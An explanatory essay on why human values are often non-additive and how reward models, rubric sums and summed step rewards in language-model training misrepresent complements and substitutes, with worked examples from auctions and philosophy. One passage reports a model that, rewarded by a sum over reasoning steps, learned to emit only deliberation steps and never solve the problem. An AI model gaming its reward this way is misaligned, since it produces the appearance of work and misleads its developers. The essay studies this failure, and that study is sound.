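# Learning human values when the worth of a combination differs from the sum of its parts

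## Complements, substitutes and how reward models add scores

People often value things in combination. A flight is worth little without somewhere to sleep at the other end, and a second hotel room for the same night adds nothing to the first. Economists have long studied such preferences, largely to design auctions that sell many items at once. These preferences also matter when developers train AI systems on human judgments. To train a language model this way, developers turn people's opinions of its answers into numbers, which they usually add to get a single score. Adding works when each part contributes its value independently of the others. When the parts interact, the total can be wrong, and training the model to raise it can make the answers worse.

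### Basic definitions

A set function v, which economists also call a valuation, assigns a value v(S) to every combination S that can be formed from n items. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) also assumes that the empty combination is worth 0 and that an extra item never lowers the value, since the owner can always throw it away.

A valuation is additive if the value of every combination is the sum of fixed values of its parts, as with a handful of coins. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) uses shoes as an example of goods whose value is not additive. Suppose a buyer would pay 1 for a left shoe, 1 for the matching right shoe and 60 for the pair. The two shoes are complements because they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the buyer would also pay 60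 for either of two pairs but only 70 for both, because one pair is enough for now. The two pairs are substitutes because they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

The marginal value of an item is what it adds to a given combination:

v(S with i) − v(S without i)

For the shoe buyer, the right shoe has a marginal value of 1 if they have nothing and 59 if they already have the left shoe. Under an additive valuation these two numbers would be equal, because an item's marginal value would not depend on what the buyer already had.

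A valuation is submodular if an item's marginal value never rises as the combination grows, which economists call diminishing returns. Lehmann and colleagues show that this is stricter than having no complements, because some items become complements only once the buyer owns something else. Suppose any one or any two volumes of a three-volume history are worth 2, and the full set is worth 3. However the set is split, the values of the parts add up to at least the value of the whole, so there are no complements in the plain sense. Yet the last volume adds 0 for a reader who owns one other volume and 1 for a reader who owns both others, so its marginal value rises and the valuation is not submodular.

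### The trip example

Both kinds of interaction appear in this example of booking a trip, adapted from *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm). There are two flights, A worth 10 and B worth 9, and three interchangeable hotels worth 1 each. A trip needs at least one flight and at least one hotel, and its value is the value of its best flight plus that of its best hotel. Any combination without both a flight and a hotel is worth 0.

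| Combination | Value |
|---|---|
| Flight A and one or more hotels | 11 |
| Flight B and one or more hotels | 10 |
| Both flights and one or more hotels | 11 |
| One or both flights, no hotel | 0 |
| Any number of hotels, no flight | 0 |

Five items give 31 non-empty combinations. Fourteen of them are worth 11, seven are worth 10 and ten are worth nothing.

A hotel adds 0 on its own. It adds 11 if the traveller already has flight A, because it brings its own 1 and also makes the flight usable. It adds 0 again if the traveller already has flight A and another hotel. The marginal value rises and then falls, so the valuation is neither submodular nor supermodular. Whether two items are substitutes can also depend on a third. The two flights are substitutes for a traveller with a hotel (they add 11 and 10 separately, and 11 together), but they add nothing, separately or together, for a traveller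 without one.

Giving each of the five items a fixed value and adding those values cannot reproduce this table. Flight A alone is worth 0 and a hotel alone is worth 0, so an additive rule that scores both correctly would have to value the pair at 0 instead of 11.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments that gives a score, which developers use as the training signal for another model. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects their choices to scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their two scores, r₁ and r₂:

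P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its parameters so that the responses people chose get high predicted probabilities. They do this by minimising −log P(chosen response preferred), averaged over all the comparisons.

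Only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so the scores have no natural zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the convention used for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. Its developers shifted the scores so that answers written by their own labelers averaged 0. Sums of scores depend on which zero is chosen. Adding 5 to every score raises the total for a set of three responses by 15 but the total for a set of two by only 10, without changing any predicted preference.

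The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, defines the training objective as the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to increase its reward, including any reward that the scoring rule gives by mistake.

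### Interactions inside a response and between responses

Reward models need not be additive. The Bradley–Terry model specifies how the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one response over the other, but not how each score is computed. In the usual design, as the textbook describes it, a language model processes the prompt and the whole response, and a small linear layer converts its final internal state into one number. The last layer is linear, but the internal state is a highly non-linear function of the text. The network can therefore give a high score to an itinerary with flight A and a hotel, and a low score to the same itinerary without the hotel. Whether it does so depends on its training data.

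A reward model that scores two responses separately cannot represent an interaction between them. Suppose a traveller gets three responses, one offering flight A, one offering flight B and one offering a hotel. Each is worth 0 by itself. Flight A and the hotel are worth 11 together, but the two flights together are worth 0. If the reward model gives each response its correct stand-alone value, all three scores are 0. No formula that combines only these scores, whether a sum, a maximum or a product, can then distinguish the useful pair from the useless one.

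Comparison data contains no information about what two responses are worth together. A rater sees them side by side but is asked only which is better.

### Where addition enters

**Criteria in a rubric.** For many tasks no program can check an answer, so developers write a rubric: a list of criteria against which a judge, usually another language model, checks the response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum,

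r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. The rule that turns several scores into one reward is the aggregation, and other rules exist; the survey's own table includes learned aggregation and products of step scores. Addition is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). It has real attractions. A developer can look up which criterion cost a response its points, and can change a weight to change what training rewards.

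A weighted sum can give quite different responses the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets only the heaviest criterion scores 3, and so does a response that meets only the other two. Suppose the heaviest criterion is a safety check. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) class safety checks as "essential", meaning that a response that fails one is invalid. Taken literally, this makes the other criteria worth nothing without the essential one, just as a hotel is worth nothing without a flight. A weighted sum still gives points for them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on such sums made a model's answers less appropriate by physicians' criteria, even as they covered more of the rubric.

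**Items in a recommendation.** X, the social network, published the code of its For You feed in January 2026. As PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes it, the system predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines them in a weighted sum. After some adjustments it sorts the posts by score and shows the top K. Taking the K highest scores is the same as choosing the K posts with the largest total, so the selection treats the value of a feed as additive. (Do this with the trip, scoring the items 10, 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the top two are both flights.)

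X's engineers deliberately masked the network so that candidate posts cannot affect each other's scores. A post's score therefore stays the same whatever else is in the batch, and the system can store it for reuse. One adjustment lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and filters remove duplicates. These handle the most obvious substitutes, but on this description, posts from two accounts that make the same point in different words would both keep their full scores.

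Complements are harder to correct for afterwards. *RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to become a guitarist. The shopper needs a guitar, a tuner, picks, a strap, a case and strings, and has little use for several guitars, however relevant each one is. Aouali and colleagues therefore train a set-level reward, a model that scores the request and the whole set of products together.

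**Responses scored separately.** During training, a language model often writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them one at a time, in large part because comparing them in pairs takes more computation. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that comparing every pair in a group of G takes G(G − 1)/2 evaluations. For a group of eight, that means 28 evaluations instead of 8, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Both orders are needed because judges, especially smaller ones, often change their verdict when the order changes.

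Judging responses together can make their scores more consistent. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 prompts and eight responses to each, in which a judge either scored responses independently or ranked all those that had passed a correctness check at once. Over four repetitions, the average variance of the rewards was 0.026 with independent scoring and 0.016 with joint ranking. But joint ranking still gives each response a separate reward and doesn't measure the worth of the group. If a user wants eight different ideas, eight copies of the best idea get the highest total reward. *Poly-EPO* (2026) distinguishes standard reinforcement learning, which rewards each response independently, from set reinforcement learning, which gives one reward to a whole set of responses.

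**Steps in a long task.** In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They assumed that the chance of preferring a clip depended on the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. *PrefO2O* (2026), on learning from comparisons of behaviour, still uses the same sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding rewards allows algorithms to use Bellman's principle, under which the value of a plan is the reward now plus the value of what follows. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) gives this as the benefit of the assumption.

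The assumption that rewards add up fails for a robot mapping a building, since a second visit to a room adds less to the map than the first. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study such tasks and prove that when rewards have diminishing returns, even an approximately best plan is, in general, computationally hard to find. One could still sum the rewards by including the full history in each state, but the number of states would then grow about as fast as the number of combinations.

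Reasoning tasks tend to go wrong in the other direction because their steps are complements, so one false step can ruin a proof. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that when step rewards are summed, a few high-reward steps can make up for incorrect ones. *Stop Summation* (2025) found this in training, where a model rewarded by the sum over steps learned to produce only steps of deliberation and never solved the problem. Its remedy was to value the whole chain by its worst step. Ordinary RLHF mostly avoids the issue because it gives one reward to the complete response.

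### Combinatorial auctions

Auction designers ran into the same problem earlier. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on combinations of items as well as on single items. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, list uses in truckload transport, bus routes, industrial procurement and radio spectrum. A mobile phone operator may value licences in two adjacent cities at more than the sum of their separate values, because its customers want to roam between them. When the United States sold its synthetic rubber plants after the Second World War, Congress had not provided for bids on combinations. Lehmann and colleagues recount that Shell submitted one anyway, for three plants, and that it exceeded the sum of the other bids for those plants. Congress voted to accept Shell's bid.

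Bidding on combinations is difficult because there are so many of them. With n items, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations: 31 for the five items of the trip, 1,048,575 for 20 items, and more than a billion for 30. Valuing even one combination can take real effort. Blum and colleagues write that, in practice, bidders therefore leave most combinations out. They spend effort on some they will not win and miss others they would have won.

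A rubric with 20 criteria has the same 1,048,575 non-empty patterns of criteria that a response might meet, far too many for a rater to judge. Adding scores reduces this to 20 weights. Auction researchers wanted a similar saving without giving up complements and substitutes, so they developed compact notations for stating combined values, and methods for asking a person only the questions that affect the decision. The same problem arises outside auctions. Zinkevich and colleagues also describe a software agent that has to find out what its user wants from a vacation before it can buy her one, which is close to the position of an AI assistant today.

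The importance of these interactions depends on how common they are, and auction researchers disagree about complements. Lehmann and colleagues think that buyers in most practical situations show far more substitutability than complementarity. Cramton and colleagues name complements as the compelling reason for the combinatorial auctions held in practice. Both could be right, since organisers have the most reason to accept the extra complexity of a combinatorial auction when complements are strong. Feedback on language models is harder to sort into cases with complements and cases with substitutes, because a single rubric can contain an essential criterion that the others depend on and two more criteria that reward nearly the same thing.

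## Testing whether people's judgments are additive

A developer can check whether two features interact by collecting ratings of four versions of a response. Call the features a and b. One version has both, one has only a, one has only b and one has neither. The test is

I = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

I is the marginal value of a when b is present, minus its marginal value when b is absent. If I is zero, adding the features' values is correct for this pair. If I is positive, the features are complements, and if it is negative, they are substitutes.

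For flight A and a hotel in the trip example, I = 11 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 11. For the two flights, I = 11 − 11 − 10 + 0 = −10 if all four versions include a hotel, and I = 0 if none does. A result therefore holds only for the setting in which people judged the pair.

The last term is easy to forget because auction theory sets the value of nothing at 0, but raters may give a useless answer 1 or 2 points out of 10. Two of the four terms are added and two are subtracted, so adding the same number to every score leaves I unchanged, and a lenient rater does no harm if they rate all four versions.

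Existing data often lack some of the four versions. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes by consuming bundles, and finds that she learns slowly about goods she nearly always gets together. Collections of past responses are likely to have a similar gap, since careful answers tend to have both features and careless ones neither. Someone then has to write the missing versions.

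### A worked case with noisy ratings

Suppose people use a ten-point scale to rate replies to a request for a recipe. Feature a is a list of quantities and feature b is the cooking steps. A reply with neither just describes the dish.

| Reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Description only | 1 |
| Quantities | 3 |
| Steps | 4 |
| Quantities and steps | 9 |

Here I = 9 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 3, so quantities and steps are complements. An additive rule fitted to the first three rows would predict 6 for the full recipe.

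If individual ratings scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 2, and 25 different people rate each version, each average has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4. Since I combines four averages, its standard error is twice as large, 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for I then runs from about 1.4 to 4.6, which is good evidence of complements. With only four people per version, the interval would run from about −0.9 to 6.9, so I could be negative or positive.

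Interactions take more data to measure than ordinary effects. Adding quantities raises the rating by 3.5 on average (by 2 without the steps and by 5 with them), with a standard error of only 0.4. Measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many ratings. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level would require about 125 people per version, or 500 ratings in all. A rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs, and people will value only a limited number of combinations. Even if no pair interacted, nine or ten would probably appear to at the 5% level.

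Few researchers seem to test whether judgments are additive. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a survey of 83 papers that relied on a linear model, only 15 of which tested linearity directly. One easy check is the Ramsey RESET test from econometrics. The analyst fits a weighted sum, then adds powers of its predictions, such as their squares, to the model. If these extra terms improve the fit, the weighted sum was wrong somewhere. The test doesn't show where, so the analyst still has to look at particular pairs of factors.

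### What comparisons leave open

The recipe test assumes that equal steps between numbers mean the same amount, so the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 8 to 9. If people only compare responses, we have less information. Suppose the version with neither feature has value 1, the two versions with one feature each have value 3, and the version with both has value 9. Then I = 4. Taking logarithms to base 3 changes the values to 0, 1, 1 and 2, which gives I = 0 but keeps the order the same. A monotone transformation, meaning one that preserves order, has removed the interaction, and the reverse transformation would restore it.

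One might hope that the Bradley–Terry model solves this, because it uses how often people prefer one response and not just which one they prefer. It solves it only by choosing a scale. The same model can be written with strengths w = e^r in place of scores r:

P(response 1 preferred) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 are additive, but the matching strengths of 1, 2.7, 2.7 and 7.4 are not, since their I is about 3. The scores and the strengths predict the same choices in every comparison, so no amount of comparison data can show which one measures value.

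Some interactions remain under every such change of scale. Flight A adds nothing for a traveller without a hotel but a great deal for a traveller with one. A transformation that preserves order must keep equal values equal and unequal values unequal, so it cannot make these two effects the same. The interaction also remains when chocolate sauce improves ice cream but ruins fish, because under an additive rule the sauce would have to help both or harm both.

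For the rest, the tester needs a unit from outside the ranking, such as money or gambles. Gambles reduce the test to a single choice between two coin flips. The first gives both features on heads and neither on tails. The second gives only a on heads and only b on tails. If the person values gambles at their expected value, the first is worth I/2 more than the second, so preferring it indicates complements. However, a cautious person may avoid the first coin flip simply because it can leave them with nothing.

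### The philosophical case against adding

Philosophers have argued about additive value for over a century, mostly without numbers. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. His first example is awareness of a beautiful object, which has great value even though the object has little value if nobody is aware of it and awareness of something dull may have none.

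In Moore's account, the parts keep the same value wherever they occur, and the extra value belongs to the whole. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to let the value of a part change with its context. The choice between these views makes little difference to anyone collecting ratings, because both allow any four totals in the test.

*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives further examples. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. A life that gets steadily better may be preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if the days in each have the same total value. Critics reply that some of these cases confuse value in itself with useful effects. For example, a varied life may seem better than a monotonous one only because monotony is boring, but then the value of the days should already reflect the boredom.

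To find out whether a factor matters morally, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In a famous pair from James Rachels (1975), one man drowns his young cousin and another finds his cousin already drowning and lets it happen. The two seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and so none in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objected in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that this inference assumes additivity. Rachels measured the factor's marginal value in one setting and applied it to another, which is valid only if the factor doesn't interact with whatever else changes. A developer makes the same assumption if they add a citation to one kind of answer, see no change in the ratings, and drop citations from the rubric for every kind.

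Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives a precise version of the objection. It examines a model in which each factor counts +1 if present and −1 if absent, each has a weight, and one ought to act if the weighted sum is above zero. Suppose a bomb has a switch in London and a switch in Chicago, and explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are up now, and two villains are each trying to flip a different switch. We ought to panic if exactly one villain succeeds. The two factors are whether each villain succeeds, with weights w₁ and w₂. We should stay calm if both succeed, so w₁ + w₂ < 0, and also if neither does, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights work.

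Keeling grants that defenders of additivity can reply that the real reason to panic is the explosion, and that the villains matter only as its causes. Keeling argues that they face a harder problem, which is that the model cannot cover both cases where two factors are needed and cases where either is enough. If one factor alone must never suffice, the two weights have to be equal, and then a case with one present and one absent sums to exactly zero. The model must either always count zero as a pass, which makes either factor enough, or always count it as a fail, which makes both necessary.

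Keeling thinks no plausible modification saves the model as a theory of reasons. A developer can avoid the problem more easily, because the pass mark can differ from task to task. If two criteria are worth one point each, a pass mark of 2 requires both and a pass mark of 1 requires at least one. Pass or fail verdicts can therefore fit a sum with a pass mark perfectly even when the criteria are strong complements, so a tester who wants to find interactions should collect graded ratings.

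### Replies from defenders of additive value

One reply is to change the list of parts. Kant held that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Suppose the values are as follows.

| Person | Value | Gets what they deserve? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 8 | Yes |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 5 | No |
| Vicious and unhappy | 3 | Yes |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | No |

For virtue and happiness, I = 8 − 5 − 0 + 3 = 6. But Schwarz, a philosopher who defends additivity, says that the virtuous person's happiness is good because it is deserved. If the features are instead virtue and getting what one deserves, then virtue is worth 5, desert is worth 3, and I = 8 − 5 − 3 + 0 = 0. Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how to describe values, so when they don't add up, he concludes that we have not yet found what we ultimately care about.

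This is a good way to improve a rubric. "States the right dose for this patient's weight" may well be a better criterion than separate ones for the dose and the weight. But it is useless as a defence of an existing rubric, because the constraint applies to a list of values that perhaps nobody has written down yet. It also makes additivity impossible to test, because any failure can be blamed on the list.

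Michael Zimmerman denies that some of the parts have a value to add. The main example in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman, 2015) is John's pleasure at Mary's pain. Suppose this is worth −10, while John's being pleased, considered alone, is worth +5. If no other part has value, the whole is worth 15 less than the sum of its parts. Zimmerman answers that John's being pleased is too thinly described to count as good, bad or neutral. The pleasure could be innocent or malicious, and we should not assign it a value until we know which. This keeps values additive, but only by counting the pleasure and its object as one item. A rubric based on this view would score the two features together.

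The most ambitious defence derives additivity from general principles. In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Wedgwood considers how different values, such as price and food quality in a choice of restaurant, combine into an overall verdict. His argument adapts the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining different people's preferences. It assumes that each value, and the overall verdict, can be measured on a scale where a gamble is worth its expected value. It also assumes that if two options score equally on every value, neither is better overall, and that an option is better overall if it scores higher on some value and lower on none. It follows that the overall verdict is a weighted sum of the separate values.

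The two coin flips from earlier show where the result comes from. In both, there is a 50% chance of getting a and a 50% chance of getting b. If a and b stand for two separate values, the coin flips are equally good with respect to each value, so by assumption they are equally good overall, which is only possible if I = 0. A person who would rather have both or neither than one without the other has to reject the assumption. Wedgwood finds the assumption plausible but doesn't claim to defend it fully.

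Even if the assumption is right, it doesn't justify adding up the items on a checklist. Wedgwood adds up values, and particular facts may interact in how they serve a value. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, yet together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. For Wedgwood, both facts bear on a single value, how unpleasant the run would be, so they shouldn't be added. Most rubric criteria are much closer to particular facts like these than to ultimate values.

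### Interviews about kidneys

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied how people without a theory combine considerations by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient matter. They then chose one patient from each of three pairs, explaining their reasons as they went. Each profile gave six facts, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents and the time on the waiting list.

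Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, so two children counted no more than one. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. A model that multiplies each feature, such as the number of children, by a fixed weight fits these rules poorly. But a threshold on a single feature doesn't show that two features interact. An additive model may still work if it records only whether a patient has children, instead of how many.

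Some participants' judgments did include genuine interactions, though Keswani and colleagues don't count them. Two participants said that a patient's children matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which suggests that the children are too. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in the previous pair because the two patients were more similar in every other respect.

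One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Taken literally, this rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 17 and has one, C would gain 14 and has two, and a gap of up to five years counts as close. Then B beats A and C beats B on dependents, but A beats C on years. No set of scores, additive or not, can reproduce these choices.

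Other results suggest that people's judgments are additive. Several participants gave each patient points and compared totals. When the interviewers described five strategies, many chose "weigh the features and add" as the closest to their own, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Four participants changed their minds during the conversation. Interviews with 20 people cannot show how common interactions are in the population, and what people say about their reasoning may not match what they do. Measuring the size of interactions requires data on many judgments. Kitch and Shah used hotel ratings, and found that a more flexible model predicted them better than a linear one.

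### Why simple sums predict so well

The strongest evidence on the other side is in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), where the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that compared human judges with weighted sums. In one study, judges predicted the grades of graduate students in psychology from ten facts about each student. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average, while a sum that gave every fact equal weight correlated 0.60. Dawes's explanation was that people are good at picking out which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them consistently.

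This supports using sums when data are scarce and judgments noisy, because a crude sum may well come closer to what people care about than a richer model that fits the errors in those judgments. It is weaker evidence that values are additive. Dawes's comparisons mostly involved predicting outcomes, such as grades, that existed independently of anyone's opinion, and a sum can predict very well even when additivity is false.

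Dawes's own review contains a striking example. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to judge the "worth" of ellipses, which the experimenters had defined as

ij + jk + ik

where i, j and k stand for size, shape and greyness. Every term is an interaction. Even so, the plain sum i + j + k had a correlation of 0.97 with worth. One can check that this is no accident. If each feature takes the values 1 to 7 and all combinations are equally common, the correlation comes out at 0.97, because raising any one feature always raises worth and most of the variation follows from that.

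Even though the sum has a correlation of 0.97 with worth over all ellipses, choosing by the sum can still give the wrong option. An ellipse with values 7, 7 and 1 has a sum of 15 and a worth of 63, while one with 5, 5 and 4 has a sum of 14 and a worth of 65. The loss here is small, but it grows when options have to trade one feature against another. If nine points are divided among the three features, the sum is always 9, but the worth is 15 for a split of 7, 1 and 1 and 27 for an even split. The correlation is high despite such cases because most pairs of ellipses differ in their sums, and the sum ranks most of those pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning also doesn't draw its options evenly from all combinations, because it pushes a model towards whatever the score rewards.

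### Interactions that come from the question

Besides missing real interactions, a badly designed test can find interactions that don't exist. The psychologist Christopher Hsee published several examples in *Less Is Better* (1998). In one, people said how much they would pay for a set of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of which were broken. People who saw both sets offered about $32 for the larger and $30 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $23 if it was the larger and $33 if it was the smaller.

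To apply the test, we take the 24 pieces as a and the extra cups and saucers as b. Hsee's participants did not price the extra pieces alone, so we assume those pieces are worth $2.

| Format | Calculation | I |
|---|---|---|
| Each set seen alone | 23 − 33 − 2 + 0 | −12 |
| Sets seen side by side | 32 − 30 − 2 + 0 | 0 |

The same goods look like strong substitutes in one format and additive in the other. In this case we know to distrust the answer that values the larger set less, because that set contains everything in the smaller one plus seven more usable pieces, and the owner can throw the broken ones away.

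Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot for a set of dinnerware, but anyone can see that some are broken. Hsee found the same pattern with ice cream. People who saw only one serving offered more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces that didn't fill a large cup, while people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces.

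People who give feedback on language models either score one response at a time, like the shopper who sees one set, or compare two responses, like the shopper who sees both. A tester should collect all four ratings in the same format, because taking v(a) and v(b) from single ratings and v(a and b) from comparisons would mix the effect of the format with the effect of the combination.

Seeing options side by side is not always better, because it can draw attention to small differences that a user who gets only one answer would never notice. Without a simple check like the broken cups, the tester can run the four versions in both formats, with different raters for each, and treat an interaction that appears in only one format as possibly caused by the way the question was asked.

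## Calculating what an additive model gets wrong

Ignoring an interaction may matter a great deal or not at all. The effect can be measured by how far the additive model's predictions are from the true values, or by how much value a system loses when it uses the model to choose a combination. For the ellipses in Dawes's review, the plain sum did very well on the first measure, but using it to choose could still lead to the wrong option.

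### The best additive fit

Suppose we know the value of every combination of n items and want the additive model that comes closest. The model predicts

w₀ + (the sum of the weights wᵢ of the items in S)

We choose the constant w₀ and the weights to minimise the squared error, averaged over all 2ⁿ combinations and counting each equally.

At the minimum, the errors average zero over the combinations that contain item i, and also over those that don't, since otherwise a change in wᵢ or w₀ would reduce the squared error. In each of these two groups, the predictions therefore have the same average as the true values. Every other item appears in exactly half of each group, so the other weights contribute equally to both averages, and the average predictions differ by exactly wᵢ. This gives

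wᵢ = (average value of combinations with i) − (average value of combinations without i)

Each combination without item i can be paired with the same combination plus i. The weight of i is therefore its average marginal value over all combinations of the other items. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, and *Symmetric approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions with applications to influence indexes* (2010) credits the least-squares result to Hammer and Holzman.

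We can now calculate how well an additive model fits the simplest complements, k items that are worth 1 together and nothing if any is missing. Only one combination in 2ᵏ has value, so the variance of the values is (1/2ᵏ)(1 − 1/2ᵏ). An item adds 1 only when the other k − 1 are all present, so its weight is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. An item that is present half the time contributes a quarter of its squared weight to the variance of the predictions, and the k items together contribute k/4ᵏ. Dividing this by the total variance gives the share that the additive model explains:

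k / (2ᵏ − 1)

| Items needed together | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 1% |

An additive model is a fair approximation for two criteria that depend on each other, but it is almost useless for a proof whose ten steps must all be right.

### The trip example

In the trip example, each item can join 16 combinations of the other four. Seven of the eight possible sets of hotels contain at least one hotel, and each set can occur with or without flight B. Flight A therefore adds 11 in the seven cases with a hotel but no flight B, 1 in the seven cases with a hotel and flight B, and 0 in the two cases with no hotel.

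| Item | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | (7 × 11 + 7 × 1) / 16 | 5.25 |
| Flight B | (7 × 10) / 16 | 4.375 |
| Each hotel | (11 + 10 + 11) / 16 | 2 |

A hotel adds value only when there is at least one flight and no other hotel, which happens in three cases. The average value of the 32 combinations, including the empty one, is 7, so the constant is about −0.81.

A system that uses these weights to choose two items takes both flights. The model predicts a value of 8.81 for them, but they are worth 0. It predicts only 6.44 for the best pair, flight A with a hotel, which is worth 11. The system makes this mistake even though the model explains 57% of the variance. If the system may choose three items, it adds a hotel to the two flights and gets 11, the most any combination is worth. How much value the system loses by using these weights therefore depends on how many items it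 may choose.

Fitting the model only to pairs, the combinations it has to choose from, does not help. The weights become 5.75, 4.75 and 1.75, and the model still ranks the pair of flights first.

Adding a term for each pair of items helps. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) explains that the best coefficient for a pair is its average interaction, the quantity I from the four-version test averaged over all combinations of the other items. It is 1.5 for flight A and a hotel, 1.25 for flight B and a hotel, −4 for two hotels and −8.75 for the two flights. With these terms the model explains 90% of the variance and chooses flight A and a hotel. Most of the correction comes from the large penalty for taking both flights. The bonus for a flight with a hotel is small because most of the combinations in the average already include another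 hotel.

### How the weights depend on the data

The best additive weights depend on how often each combination appears in the data, and real datasets do not contain every combination equally often. Suppose a competent travel agent planned every itinerary in a dataset, so each one includes at least one hotel. Their value then depends only on the flights. The best additive fit gives flight A a weight of 6, flight B a weight of 5 and each hotel a weight of 0. A developer who treated these weights as measures of importance would drop hotels from the rubric.

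Kitch and Shah prove that such data can even reverse the apparent importance of two criteria. In their example, a response that meets both criteria is worth 1, one that meets only the first is worth 1/4, and one that meets only the second is worth 0. If the data contain no responses that meet only the second, the best linear fit gives the first criterion a weight of 1/4 and the second a weight of 3/4. The second criterion looks three times as important, although it is worth nothing without the first. The ratings contain no noise, so collecting more of the same data would not correct the weights.

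### When items are substitutes

For submodular valuations, there is a limit to how much a system can lose by using fixed weights. The limit depends on the curvature, a measure that Conforti and Cornuéjols (1984) introduced in *Submodular set functions, matroids and the greedy algorithm*. For each item, we divide its marginal value when all other items are present by its value alone. The curvature is

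c = 1 − (the smallest of these ratios)

An additive valuation has c = 0, and c = 1 if some item adds no value once the owner has all the others. For the buyer who would pay 60 for one pair of shoes and 70 for two, the second pair adds 10, so c = 1 − 10/60, or about 0.83.

Suppose a system weights each item by its average marginal value and takes the k items with the highest weights. With diminishing returns, an item's marginal value is always between (1 − c) times its value alone and its full value alone, and so is its weight. So each chosen item contributes at least (1 − c) times its weight, whatever order we add them in. The chosen items' weights add up to at least as much as the weights of the best set, the k items worth the most together, because the system took the highest weights. The weights of the best set add up to at least (1 − c) times its value. The system therefore gets at least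 (1 − c)² of the best possible value.

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) gives this bound for weights estimated from data in which items appear independently. It also reports a later improvement to (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²), which is the best guarantee possible from such data.

A greedy algorithm does much better because, instead of using fixed weights, it recalculates the marginal value of every remaining item before each choice and takes the item with the highest. Conforti and Cornuéjols proved that it achieves at least (1 − e^−c)/c of the best possible value.

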